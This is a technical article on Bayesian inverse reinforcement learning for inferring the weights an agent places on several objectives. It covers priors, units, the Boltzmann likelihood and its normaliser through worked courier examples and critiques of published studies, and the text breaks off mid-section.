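# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for objective weights: priors, likelihoods, sampling and the rationality coefficient

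## Inferring the weights an agent puts on its objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is trying to obtain from the agent's behaviour. Older methods produced a single reward, while the Bayesian version produces a probability distribution over possible rewards. Many agents pursue several objectives at once. A driver, for example, may want to arrive soon and use little fuel, but the fastest road is often not the one that uses the least fuel. If an observer already knows the objectives, the only unknown part of the reward is a short list of numbers, called weights, that set how much each objective counts relative to the others. The agent whose behaviour is observed is called the demonstrator and may be a person or a trained program.

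Asking the demonstrator for the weights rarely works well, and behaviour is often easier to obtain than a reliable number. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a portfolio manager who knows that profit matters more to them than risk but cannot tell whether the weight on profit should be 0.7 or 0.8. A small error in the stated weight can lead to a quite different course of action.

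### Rewards, returns and weights

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. The return is the total discounted reward, which is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, so a perfect demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

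In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the reward is a list with one entry per objective. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the trade-off between travel time and safety as an example. The vector return is the discounted sum of these lists, computed entry by entry. Suppose a courier robot takes a fast street and then a safe one, earning (1, 0) for speed and safety on the first step and (0, 1) on the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its vector return is (1, 0.9).

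Two vector returns often have no obvious order. If the components are speed and safety, (1, 0.9) is better than (0.7, 1.2) on speed but worse on safety. Linear scalarisation ranks the returns by a weighted sum. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, the first return scores 0.96 and the second 0.90. Swapping the weights changes the scores to 0.94 and 1.00, which reverses the ranking. Because the sum is linear, weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and then weighting the totals. For any fixed weights, the problem therefore reduces to an ordinary decision process with a single reward, which standard planning methods can solve.

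Only the proportions of the weights affect the ranking. Weights of 2 and 1 rank every pair of routes as 2/3 and 1/3 do, so most authors use non-negative weights that sum to one. These weight vectors form the weight simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplex for a household robot with weights on time efficiency, exploration and safety. In its example, (0, 0.3, 0.7) suits a search at midnight near a sleeping child, and (1, 0, 0) suits an owner in a hurry. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their objectives, so with 2/3 on speed and 1/3 on safety, one unit of speed is worth two units of safety.

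An agent does not always choose the option that is best on its most heavily weighted objective. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who weights time twice as heavily as fuel. The city route uses 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and the highway uses 2.1 and 1.2. Weighted and counted as losses, these total −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the traveller takes the highway even though it is slower. If the two weights sum to 1, the traveller prefers the city route only when the weight on time exceeds 8/11, about 0.73. Someone who saw the traveller take the highway might therefore wrongly conclude that fuel matters more to them than time.

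### A courier with two choices

A courier robot that faces two choices provides an example of the inference that can be checked by hand. The robot has two objectives, speed with weight w and safety with weight 1 − w, so w alone fixes the weight vector. Each route ends the trip, so its score equals the Q-value of choosing it.

| Choice | Route | Return (speed, safety) | Score | Better route when |
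|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | w | w is above 1/2 |
| 1 | B | (0, 1) | 1 − w | w is below 1/2 |
| 2 | C | (1, 0) | w | w is above 2/3 |
| 2 | D | (0, 2) | 2(1 − w) | w is below 2/3 |

Route C is better than D when w is larger than 2(1 − w), so the second threshold is w = 2/3. A perfect courier takes B and D when w is below 1/2, A and D when w is between 1/2 and 2/3, and A and C when w is above 2/3. No value of w makes B and C both the better routes.

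Inverse reinforcement learning uses this table in reverse, to infer the weights from the choices. Suppose the courier takes A and then D. It has given up one unit of safety for a unit of speed but refused to give up two, so it values a unit of speed at between one and two units of safety, which puts w between 1/2 and 2/3. A weight of 0.51 explains these choices exactly as well as 0.66 does, and if the courier never makes mistakes, watching it repeat them a thousand times adds no information.

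A single estimate of w, such as the midpoint 7/12 (about 0.58), does not show how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose the courier must choose between a new fast route, (1, 0), and a new safe route, (0, 1.5). The fast route is better when w exceeds 0.6, so the midpoint predicts the safe route. But weights between 0.6 and 2/3 fit the record just as well and predict the fast route. If every weight in the range is equally credible, the courier has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the safe route and a 40 per cent chance of choosing the fast one.

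Bayes' rule keeps the whole range in play:

p(w | behaviour) = p(behaviour | w) × p(w) / p(behaviour)

The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights before anyone sees the behaviour. The likelihood, p(behaviour | w), is the probability of the behaviour if w were the true weight. The posterior is their product, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose there are only three candidate weights, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, each with prior probability 1/3, and the courier picks the better route nine times in ten. It again takes A and then D. At w = 0.6 both picks are the better ones, so the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At w = 0.3 route A is a mistake, and at w = 0.9 route D is, so the likelihood in each case is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The posterior probabilities are therefore 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. A fixed error rate is crude, since a real chooser presumably makes more mistakes when two routes are almost equally good.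 The Boltzmann model, which most of this literature uses, makes mistakes less likely as the gap between the routes grows.

### Methods that return one vector

A good deal of work on multi-objective preference inference reports a single vector all the same. Lu and colleagues treat the problem as regression, in a method they name dynamic weight-based preference inference. They first train an agent that can act on any weights it receives as input. They run this agent at weights from across the simplex, record the total reward vector that each run earns, and train a neural network to go the other way, from reward vector to weights, with squared error as the loss. A new demonstration then needs one pass through the network. One of their tests is a grid world in which the agent loses a point per time step and ends the episode by reaching one of ten treasures. Each treasure is the best target for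 some range of weights on treasure: the second for 0.06 to 0.07 only, the tenth for anything from 0.51 to 1.0. For the tenth the network returned 0.75. Lu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it falls in the right range, and by that standard the method got all ten treasures right, even from demonstrations with a wasted step or two. In a longer version of the work under the same title, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) defend the standard. The best policy changes only at certain corner weights, these divide the simplex into regions, and any vector in the right region reproduces the behaviour. (The courier's corner weights are 1/2 and 2/3.)

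The figure of 0.75 arises because a network that minimises squared error tends towards the average of all the training weights that lead to the same return, and the middle of the range from 0.51 to 1.0 is about 0.755. For the ninth treasure, with a range of 0.34 to 0.50, the network returned 0.42. The method therefore comes close to computing the mean of a Bayesian posterior, with the distribution of training weights as the prior, but it does not report the posterior's width. That width is not needed to reproduce the behaviour in the same grid, but it matters for finding the exchange rate, because a unit of treasure is worth about one time step at a weight of 0.51 and nineteen at 0.95.

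Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer their weight vector by matching behaviour. Their algorithm starts with some weights, computes the resulting policy, and adjusts the weights until that policy visits each state and takes each action there as often as the demonstrator's does. They tested it on simulated drivers in a network of 714 road segments adapted from Shanghai, with weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver had true weights of (0, 0.33, 0.67). The algorithm matched this driver's routes exactly in all ten runs, but the weights it learned averaged (0.148, 0.405, 0.447). More data would not have helped, because the algorithm already had the driver's complete policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the error to correlation, because fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on these roads and weight can therefore shift from one to the other without changing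 any route. The error did affect comparisons between random pairs of routes, most of which no sensible driver would take. The learned model agreed with the driver's ranking on 95 per cent of these pairs.

In the same article the method recovered the weights of simulated firefighters almost perfectly. The firefighters had only two objectives, and they chose with some randomness, favouring better actions without always taking the best, whereas the drivers always took their best route. The difference in randomness probably matters as much as the correlation does. A perfect chooser behaves identically across a whole region of weights, as the courier does between 1/2 and 2/3, while a noisy chooser's choice frequencies can shift with every small change in the weights. An observer who knows how the demonstrator makes mistakes can therefore use them to infer the weights.

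### From a distribution over rewards to a distribution over weights

The Bayesian treatment dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a typical problem contains "too little information" to determine a single answer. In their example, a process with four states, at least three quite different kinds of reward function explain the same policy. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise its reward and that its policy does not change over time. The second assumption let them multiply the probabilities of the individual actions to get the probability of the whole record, and they made each action more probable the higher its Q-value. They then added a prior over reward functions. The method does not need the expert's full policy, tolerates mistakes by the expert, and can combine evidence from several experts. Ramachandran and Amir also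 proved that an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which returns one reward function, finds the most probable point of such a posterior under one particular prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

In their version, the unknown is a separate reward for every state. Knowing the objectives makes the problem much smaller. If the reward is a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards, the weights determine the reward in every state, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over the reward functions those objectives can produce. On the Shanghai roads, this replaces 714 unknown numbers with two, because the third weight follows from the others. Bayes' rule still applies. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) apply it directly to the weights, using as evidence an expert's answers about which of two trajectories is better. One of their simulated agents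 delivers packages and can also help people, clean tiles or steer around vases. After each answer, they update the posterior and continue training the agent with the posterior mean as its weights. More recently, *Learning What Matters Now* describes an agent that keeps a probability distribution over weights that drift with context, and updates it from recent interaction.

To infer a particular demonstrator's weights, an analyst first defines the weight space by listing the objectives and choosing their units. The analyst then chooses a prior over that space and a likelihood, which has to include some assumption about how the demonstrator makes mistakes. The next step is to compute the posterior. A fine grid of values of w is enough for the courier, but with more objectives analysts usually use random sampling. The analyst then works out what the posterior implies about exchange rates and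 about the next choice. Finally, the analyst checks that the inferred weights would actually produce the observed behaviour. This check is easy to skip because the earlier steps give a result whether or not the model fits. For example, with a likelihood that allows for mistakes, a courier that took B and then C would get a plausible-looking posterior, although no value of w favours both routes.

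## Choosing the units, the weight space and the prior

A weight is the amount of score per unit of an objective, so it has no meaning until the analyst fixes the units. Suppose a courier values a unit of speed and a unit of safety equally, so that the weight on speed, w, is 0.5 and the weight on safety is also 0.5. If the analyst then multiplies every safety value by ten, the weight on safety must shrink to a tenth to keep the same ranking of routes. The weights become (0.5, 0.05), or (0.909, 0.091) after rescaling to sum to one. So w rises from 0.5 to 0.909 even though the courier's behavior hasn't changed.

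A prior does not adjust in this way automatically. One that is uniform in the new units is not neutral in the old ones. Its density in terms of the old w is 10/(1 + 9w)², which falls from 10 at w = 0 to 0.1 at w = 1, so it strongly favours safety. The table shows how this changes the inference about the courier that picks the better route nine times in ten and has taken A and then D. All the ranges of w are in the old units.

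| Range of w | Likelihood | Prior, uniform in old units | Posterior | Prior, uniform in new units | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.909 | 0.675 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.81 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.043 | 0.289 |
| above 2/3 | 0.09 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.048 | 0.035 |

With the old units, the analyst concludes that w probably lies between 1/2 and 2/3, the range in which both choices are right. With the new units, the analyst concludes that the courier probably cares more about safety and took A by mistake. More observations remove most of this disagreement. If the courier repeats the pair of choices twice more, the middle range has 97 per cent of the posterior probability even under the second prior. But the likelihood is flat inside that range, so further repeats can't show where in it w lies. This affects the earlier prediction about a new fast route, which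 the courier should prefer if w is above 0.6. For a perfect courier, the probability of that preference was 40 per cent under the first prior, but it is 34 per cent under the second, however many times the choices are repeated.

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several criteria, ran into the same problem when they asked people for weights directly. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that a weight has to reflect both how important a criterion is and how far it varies among the options. In their view, a question about importance alone has no mathematical meaning because it leaves out the amounts. They recommend swing weights, for which a person compares moving one criterion from its worst level to its best with doing the same for another. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights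 in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested whether people adjust for the range unprompted. When he asked for importance directly, the weights did not change with the range. Swing weights did change, but less than they should have. An analyst who writes down a prior because "safety matters somewhat more than speed" is relying on an importance weight of this kind, and should first ask what amounts of safety and speed are being compared.

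### Putting returns on a common scale

The usual remedy is to standardise each objective before choosing the prior. This always requires picking a reference amount, which means assuming how much counts as a lot.

Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest return and divides by the range, so that each objective runs from 0 to 1. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with the smallest and largest returns seen so far in training. A weight then applies to the full range from worst to best return. However, a single outlier run can stretch that range, and updating the extremes during training changes the unit, so a weight of 0.5 can represent different tradeoffs early and late in training.

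The range also depends on which options the analyst includes. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style, and is comparing cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching that $200 spread over a scale from 0 to 10 makes the cheapest car win with a score of 7.0, although it beats the others only on price. If the buyer corrects the weights for the narrow range, the weight on price drops from 0.7 to 0.179 and the most expensive car wins easily. Monat proposes setting the ends of the scale from the buyer's wider experience rather than from the options being compared. For the courier, that would mean using the range of safety over all the routes it might plausibly meet.

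*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the minimum and maximum only over trajectories with similar preference weights. Its training data are labelled with their weights. Using this method to infer weights would be circular, because the unit would depend on the weights being inferred.

Another option is to divide by a measure of spread. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares normalizing returns from a population of policies with the mean and standard deviation against using the median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). The median and interquartile range worked better there, because a robot that falls over earns a huge negative reward and a few falls distort the standard deviation. But if accidents happen in fewer than a quarter of runs and every other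 run scores zero, a safety objective has an interquartile range of zero, which makes the division impossible.

Subtracting a constant from the total return of every route doesn't change their ranking, but subtracting it from the reward at every step can if some routes have more steps than others, because the longer routes lose more.

In MORAL, Peschl and colleagues take each objective from a separate expert and divide its reward by the size of the return that expert earns. They do this because, with large raw rewards, a single answer from the person they question could leave much of the weight space with almost no posterior probability. The method assumes that every objective has an expert to serve as the reference, and that the expert's return is not close to zero.

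Finally, the analyst can set the scales by hand. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) scores a pair of vehicles by how far they deviate from preferred values, and divides each deviation by a scale chosen so that equal weights mean equal influence. The scale is 0.3 m for the distance between the vehicles and 0.2 m/s for speed. The planner uses weights of 2.00 for distance and 3.00 for speed, so a speed error of 0.2 m/s counts 1.5 times as much as a distance error of 0.3 m. Dividing the weights by these scales gives 6.7 per metre and 15 per metre per second, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios are correct, but calculating the second requires the scales as well as the weights.

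One could also do without weights. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki et al., 2020) lets the user limit how far each objective may move the policy from its current form, so multiplying a reward by ten changes nothing. But these limits are not exchange rates, so anyone who wants to know how much safety a demonstrator gives up for speed still needs units. It seems best to choose the units before looking at the behaviour, keep the conversion factors, and state the prior as a belief about exchange rates between amounts that a person can picture.

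### Simplex or unit ball

After fixing the units, the analyst has to decide which weight vectors are possible. One option is the simplex, but work on robots that learn from human preferences often uses the unit ball, the set of all vectors with Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of at most 1. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents the method DemPref, which starts from a uniform prior over this ball. The extended version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), keeps the same bound on length.

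The ball allows negative weights, which matters when a person might like or dislike a feature, such as the height at which a robot arm carries a cup. The simplex gives negative weights a prior probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, their posterior probability stays zero whatever the person does. A simplex analysis will therefore give a driver who prefers danger a safety weight near zero. But when more of each objective is clearly better, the ball puts most of its probability on weights already known to be wrong. Only a quarter of a disc has both weights non-negative, and with ten objectives the share is 1 in 1,024. Peschl and colleagues compromise by using a uniform prior on the non-negative part of the ball.

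The two spaces also treat length differently. The length of the weight vector doesn't affect a perfect demonstrator's choices, and *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) makes this explicit by extending the simplex to a cone that contains every positive multiple of every weight vector. Length does matter for a noisy demonstrator, because doubling all the weights doubles every gap in score, which under the Boltzmann model has the same effect as doubling the rationality coefficient β. The ball therefore contains short vectors that describe an erratic demonstrator and longer vectors in the same direction that describe a reliable one. Morales and Ferreri's model has no separate β, and larger weights mean a more deterministic driver.

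The simplex does not avoid this problem, because its vectors all sum to one but differ in Euclidean length: (1, 0) has length 1 and (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.707. The courier's second choice, with β set to 2, is an example. It is between C, with return (1, 0), and D, with return (0, 2). Under the Boltzmann model, the courier takes the better of two routes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)).

- With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the gap is 0.5 and the courier takes D 73 per cent of the time.
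- Stretching the same weights to a Euclidean length of 1 gives (0.707, 0.707). The gap becomes 0.707 and the courier takes D 80 per cent of the time.
- With weights of (1, 0), the gap is 1 under both conventions, and the courier takes C 88 per cent of the time.

The factor that converts β from one convention to the other depends on the weights, so a value copied from a paper that uses the other convention will be wrong by an amount that varies across the weight space. The factor also grows with the number of objectives. Ten equal weights that sum to one have a length of 0.316, so β has to be more than three times as large on the simplex to describe the same behaviour.

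A third choice is to leave the weights unbounded. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds its prior on a standard Gaussian for each weight and keeps a separate β in the likelihood. These priors behave differently as objectives are added, as seen in the typical (root-mean-square) length of the weight vector under each.

| Prior | Negative weights | Typical length, 2 objectives | Typical length, 10 objectives |
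|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the simplex | no | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Uniform on the unit ball | yes | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Uniform on its non-negative part | no | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Standard Gaussian | yes | 1.41 | 3.16 |

With β held fixed, going from two objectives to ten halves the typical length of the weight vector on the simplex and more than doubles it under the Gaussian. Either change alters how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be, which the analyst probably didn't intend.

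### The Dirichlet prior

On the simplex the standard family of priors is the Dirichlet distribution. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023), for example, uses it for the weights of a decision maker because its draws sum to one by construction. For K objectives it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and the density

p(w) = (1/B(α)) × w₁^(α₁−1) × w₂^(α₂−1) × … × w_K^(α_K−1)

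where B(α) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Writing α₀ for the sum of the parameters, the mean of weight i is mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀ and its variance is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(α₀ + 1). The proportions of the parameters set the average weights, and their total, the concentration, sets how tightly the distribution gathers around that average. For the courier, parameters of (6, 4) give w a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Parameters of (60, 40) keep the mean and cut the standard deviation to 0.05. It is tempting to read α₀ as a number of earlier observations. That reading is right when the data are counts of categories, but a route choice under the Boltzmann model carries a different amount of information depending on the routes, so here it is only a loose analogy.

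Setting every Dirichlet parameter to 1 gives the uniform prior. With two objectives, each weight is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With many objectives, large weights are improbable because the weights must sum to one. Under a uniform prior over K objectives, the probability that a given weight exceeds t is (1 − t)^(K−1). For ten objectives and t = 0.3, that is 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent. The probability that any of the ten objectives has more than half the weight is 10 × 0.5⁹, or about 2 per cent. A uniform prior over many objectives is therefore a fairly strong assumption that the demonstrator cares a little about nearly everything, even if the analyst chose it to avoid taking a position.

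Parameters below 1 express the opposite belief. The density then rises towards the edges of the simplex, where some weights are close to zero. With ten objectives and every parameter at 0.1, each weight still averages 0.1, but the probability that one objective has more than half the total is 77 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when every parameter is 1. Telgarsky (2013), in *Dirichlet draws are sparse with high probability*, proved more generally that with n weights and every parameter at 1/n, the number of weights above 1/n is, with high probability, at most about 6 ln n. This bound is 41 for a thousand objectives, but for ten it is 14, which is no use because there are only ten weights. The remaining weights are tiny but not zero. *Minimax Optimal Bayesian Aggregation* (2014) points out that a Dirichlet distribution gives probability zero to any vector with an exact zero in it, so an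 analyst who wants to test whether the courier ignores safety altogether has to add that case to the prior separately.

Ramachandran and Amir made comparable choices for the reward of each state. They suggested a uniform prior for an analyst with no information, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends for planning problems in which a few goal states have high reward. For adventure games, where similar situations tend to have similar rewards, they used an Ising prior, a model from the physics of magnets that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states.

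### Weights that go together

Under a Dirichlet prior, any two weights are negatively correlated whatever its parameters, because more for one leaves less for the rest. The prior therefore cannot express, for example, a courier company's finding that customers who care about safety usually care about gentle handling too. Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, met the same limitation when modelling the mixture of topics in a document. They noted that one can draw from a Dirichlet by drawing independent Gamma variables and dividing by their sum, so its components are independent except for the constraint on the total.

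Their alternative was the logistic-normal distribution. To sample from it, one draws a vector from a Gaussian with any covariance, exponentiates each entry and divides the results by their sum. A positive covariance between the safety and handling entries lets those two weights rise together while the speed weight falls.

With two objectives, the logistic-normal amounts to a Gaussian on the logarithm of the exchange rate, which makes it easy to set. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.17, a unit of speed is worth between a tenth of a unit and ten units of safety with 95 per cent probability. Recording safety in numbers ten times larger adds ln 10, about 2.3, to the mean and leaves the shape unchanged, whereas a change of units took the uniform distribution outside the Dirichlet family. However, the logistic-normal has no formula for the mean weight, and ten objectives need 9 means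 and 45 variances and covariances, where a Dirichlet needs 10 parameters. Few analysts know enough to fill in 45 numbers, so the extra freedom is mostly useful when there are data on earlier demonstrators.

Other data can also supply the prior directly. Palan and colleagues use a person's demonstrations to form a rough distribution over weights, then use it as the prior for a series of questions about which of two trajectories the person prefers. In simulation, this method needed fewer questions to learn the reward than starting from a uniform prior.

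### A robot that had never seen mud

The effect of a prior is clearest when the behaviour contains no evidence about one of the objectives. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) studied such a case in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. In a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud, a person steered a ground robot almost entirely along asphalt, in an area that had no mud. The robot then had to cross parts of the village that had mud.

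Ellis and colleagues modelled the reward as a weighted sum of three terrain features. Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate vectors, few enough to compute the posterior by evaluating every one. They set β to 0.3, on their scale of 0 to 1, to express fairly low confidence in the driver. They tried two priors. The first was uniform but excluded the four vectors whose weights were all equal. The second was a Dirichlet that encoded a known preference between terrains, applied after converting each candidate to positive numbers that sum to one. They do not report the Dirichlet's parameters.

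They then turned the posterior into a single weight per terrain with a rule meant to make the robot cautious. They measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all four values equally likely). If a weight's entropy is 0.99 or more, the robot uses the lowest allowed value, −2. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. For comparison, they trained a standard maximum entropy method, which returns one weight vector, on the same demonstrations.

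| | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy: grass | 0.974 | 0.759 | – |
| Entropy: mud | 0.981 | 0.797 | – |
| Entropy: asphalt | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – |
| Weight: grass | −0.258 | −0.687 | −0.304 |
| Weight: mud | −0.687 | −1.253 | 0.000 |
| Weight: asphalt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Share of time in mud, test 1 | 20.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Share of time in mud, test 2 | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
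| Share of time in mud, test 3 | 0% | 0% | 89.9% |

The shares are averages over five runs. Both Bayesian versions kept the robot completely out of mud in two of the three tests. In the second test, avoiding mud made the route much longer, 436 units against 267 with the uniform prior, but in the third the uniform version's route was slightly shorter than the baseline's.

Ellis and colleagues explain the result by uncertainty: the robot avoids mud because it is unsure about mud. Their own numbers do not support this. Every entropy in the table is below 0.99, so the cautious rule never came into play, and all the Bayesian weights are plain posterior means. Had the rule applied to mud, its weight would have been −2. (They mention that a threshold of 0.95 would have set both grass and mud to −2 under the uniform prior, which would have left the robot with no preference between them.)

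A simpler explanation for the mud weight of −0.687 is that the prior produces it without any evidence about mud. The four allowed values average −0.5. With asphalt at 1, the prior also excludes the vector in which grass and mud are both 1, which lowers the prior average for mud to −0.6. The rest of the difference follows if the demonstrations made a grass weight of 1 more probable, since mud cannot then be 1 as well. A probability of about 37 per cent for a grass weight of 1 gives mud a mean of −0.687 and an entropy of 0.981, which matches the reported entropy. The maximum entropy method also has a default, since it starts mud at zero and nothing in the demonstrations changes that. Zero happens to be higher than the −0.304 it learned for grass. The experiment is a fair demonstration that a pessimistic default keeps a robot out of unfamiliar terrain, but the default was pessimistic because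 of the list of allowed values. A list with most of its entries near 1 would have given mud a much milder penalty. With the Dirichlet prior, some of the pessimism presumably also came from the analysts' stated preference between terrains.

Asphalt raises the opposite worry, because the posterior for its weight is concentrated almost entirely on 1. An entropy of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ leaves a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵ for every value other than 1, which is strange for a driver whom the analysts trusted so little. It is stranger still because some route choices cannot identify the asphalt weight. For example, weights of (−1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) on grass, mud and asphalt rank all routes of equal length identically, since the second vector adds 1 to the reward of every step. Choices among such routes therefore cannot distinguish the two vectors.

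The certainty probably comes from the form of the likelihood. Ellis and colleagues make the likelihood of a demonstration proportional to exp(β × its weighted features), without dividing by the sum of that expression over the routes the driver could have taken. Without that sum, raising the weight on asphalt from 0 to 1 multiplies the likelihood by exp(0.3) for every unit of asphalt in the record. About 113 units are enough to produce the reported entropy, even if the whole village had been paved and the driver had had no choice. The learned weight on grass also supports this explanation. A driver who avoids grass should push its weight below the prior average of −0.6, but the weight rose to −0.258.

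## How probable the behaviour is under given weights

The likelihood contains the analyst's theory of how weights lead to choices. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; w))

Here Q(s, a; w) is the Q-value when the weights are w, and β is the rationality coefficient. The sum in the denominator, called the normaliser, runs over every action b available in s. At β = 0 all actions are equally probable, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions gives the likelihood of the whole record.

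In the courier's choice 1, route A scores w and route B scores 1 − w, so

P(A) = exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + exp(β(1 − w))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w − 1)))

The probability that the courier picks A is the logistic function of β(2w − 1). With β = 5, the value used from here on, the courier picks A half the time at w = 0.5, 73 per cent of the time at w = 0.6 and 98 per cent of the time at w = 0.9. In choice 2, the probability of D is the logistic function of β(2 − 3w).

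These formulas change the earlier inference about a courier that took A and then D. With a fixed error rate of one in ten, the candidate weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 had posterior probabilities of 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. Under the Boltzmann model, the probabilities are 0.17, 0.78 and 0.04. The two outer candidates now differ because the courier's mistake would be smaller under one than the other. At w = 0.3, taking A is worse than the alternative by 0.4, while at w = 0.9, taking D is worse by 0.7. The likelihood, which was flat between 1/2 and 2/3, now peaks near 0.58.

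Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the demonstrator's policy is stationary and that its actions are independent once w is known. The first assumption fails if a courier is still learning the city, and the second fails if it takes the safe route this afternoon because it took the fast one this morning.

The analyst must also know the transition probabilities, because the Q-values depend on them. The demonstrator must know them too, or its choices will reflect its false beliefs as well as its weights. The transition probabilities also appear as separate factors in the likelihood, but these factors do not depend on the reward, so they cancel out of the posterior (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

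An analyst who cannot compute Q-values can estimate the likelihood from other demonstrators whose rewards are already known, such as doctors whose treatment goals appear in clinical notes (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023, *KD-BIRL*). An action is then probable under a given reward if demonstrators with similar rewards took similar actions in similar states.

### Why the normaliser must stay

In Bayes' rule, the analyst can drop any factor that is the same for every w, such as p(behaviour), but not the likelihood's normaliser, which changes with w. For choice 1, the normaliser is about 24 at w = 0.5 and 149 at w = 1.

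Suppose the courier faces choice 1 twenty times and takes A 15 times and B 5 times. The full likelihood is highest where P(A) = 3/4, which means β(2w − 1) = ln 3, or w = 0.61. Without the normaliser, the likelihood becomes

exp(β(15w + 5(1 − w))) = exp(β(10w + 5))

The shortened likelihood increases up to w = 1 for any positive β. But at w = 1 the courier would take B less than once in a hundred trips, so taking it five times in twenty would be very unlikely. Compared with its value at w = 0.61, the full likelihood at w = 1 is about a million times lower, while the shortened likelihood is about 300 million times higher.

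The shortened formula measures how much the demonstrator's choices earned under each w and ignores what the alternatives would have earned. Suppose both routes offered three more units of safety, so that A returned (1, 3) and B returned (0, 4). The difference between the routes is unchanged, so the courier has no reason to choose differently, and the full likelihood stays the same. But the shortened formula becomes exp(β(65 − 50w)), which is highest at w = 0, so the same twenty choices now lead to the opposite conclusion.

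Ramachandran and Amir include a normalising constant when they define the probability of an action, but they merge it with p(behaviour) into a single constant in the formula for the posterior and leave it out of their proof that sampling is fast. The proof can probably be repaired, because bounds on the Q-values also bound the normaliser, but a sampler that follows the shortened formula draws from a different posterior. Later work, including Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and a paper by Bajgar and colleagues, writes out the full sum over actions. Mandyam and colleagues describe the older likelihood as proportional to exp(βQ), which is correct when comparing actions under one reward but easy to misread as a formula for comparing rewards.

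DemPref, like Ellis and colleagues' terrain experiment, omits the normalising term from the likelihood of demonstrations. Palan and colleagues turn demonstrations into a distribution over weights by multiplying the prior by exp(β w·Φ), where Φ is the total of each feature in the demonstrations, and Bıyık and colleagues keep this formula. For answers to questions about two trajectories, however, Palan and colleagues start from the full softmax, which includes the sum over both trajectories.

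On the unit ball, the unnormalised formula is largest at the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of Φ. For the record of 15 A and 5 B, that vector is (0.95, 0.32). Adding three units of safety to both routes changes it to (0.22, 0.97). The error would be harmless if the normaliser were roughly equal for all weight vectors of the same length, as it might be for a robot that can produce every combination of features equally easily. The later questions can also correct some of the error.

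### Q-values are linear until the policy changes

Suppose the demonstrator takes action a and then follows a fixed policy π. The expected vector return, q^π(s, a), does not depend on the weights, so the Q-value is

Q^π(s, a; w) = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

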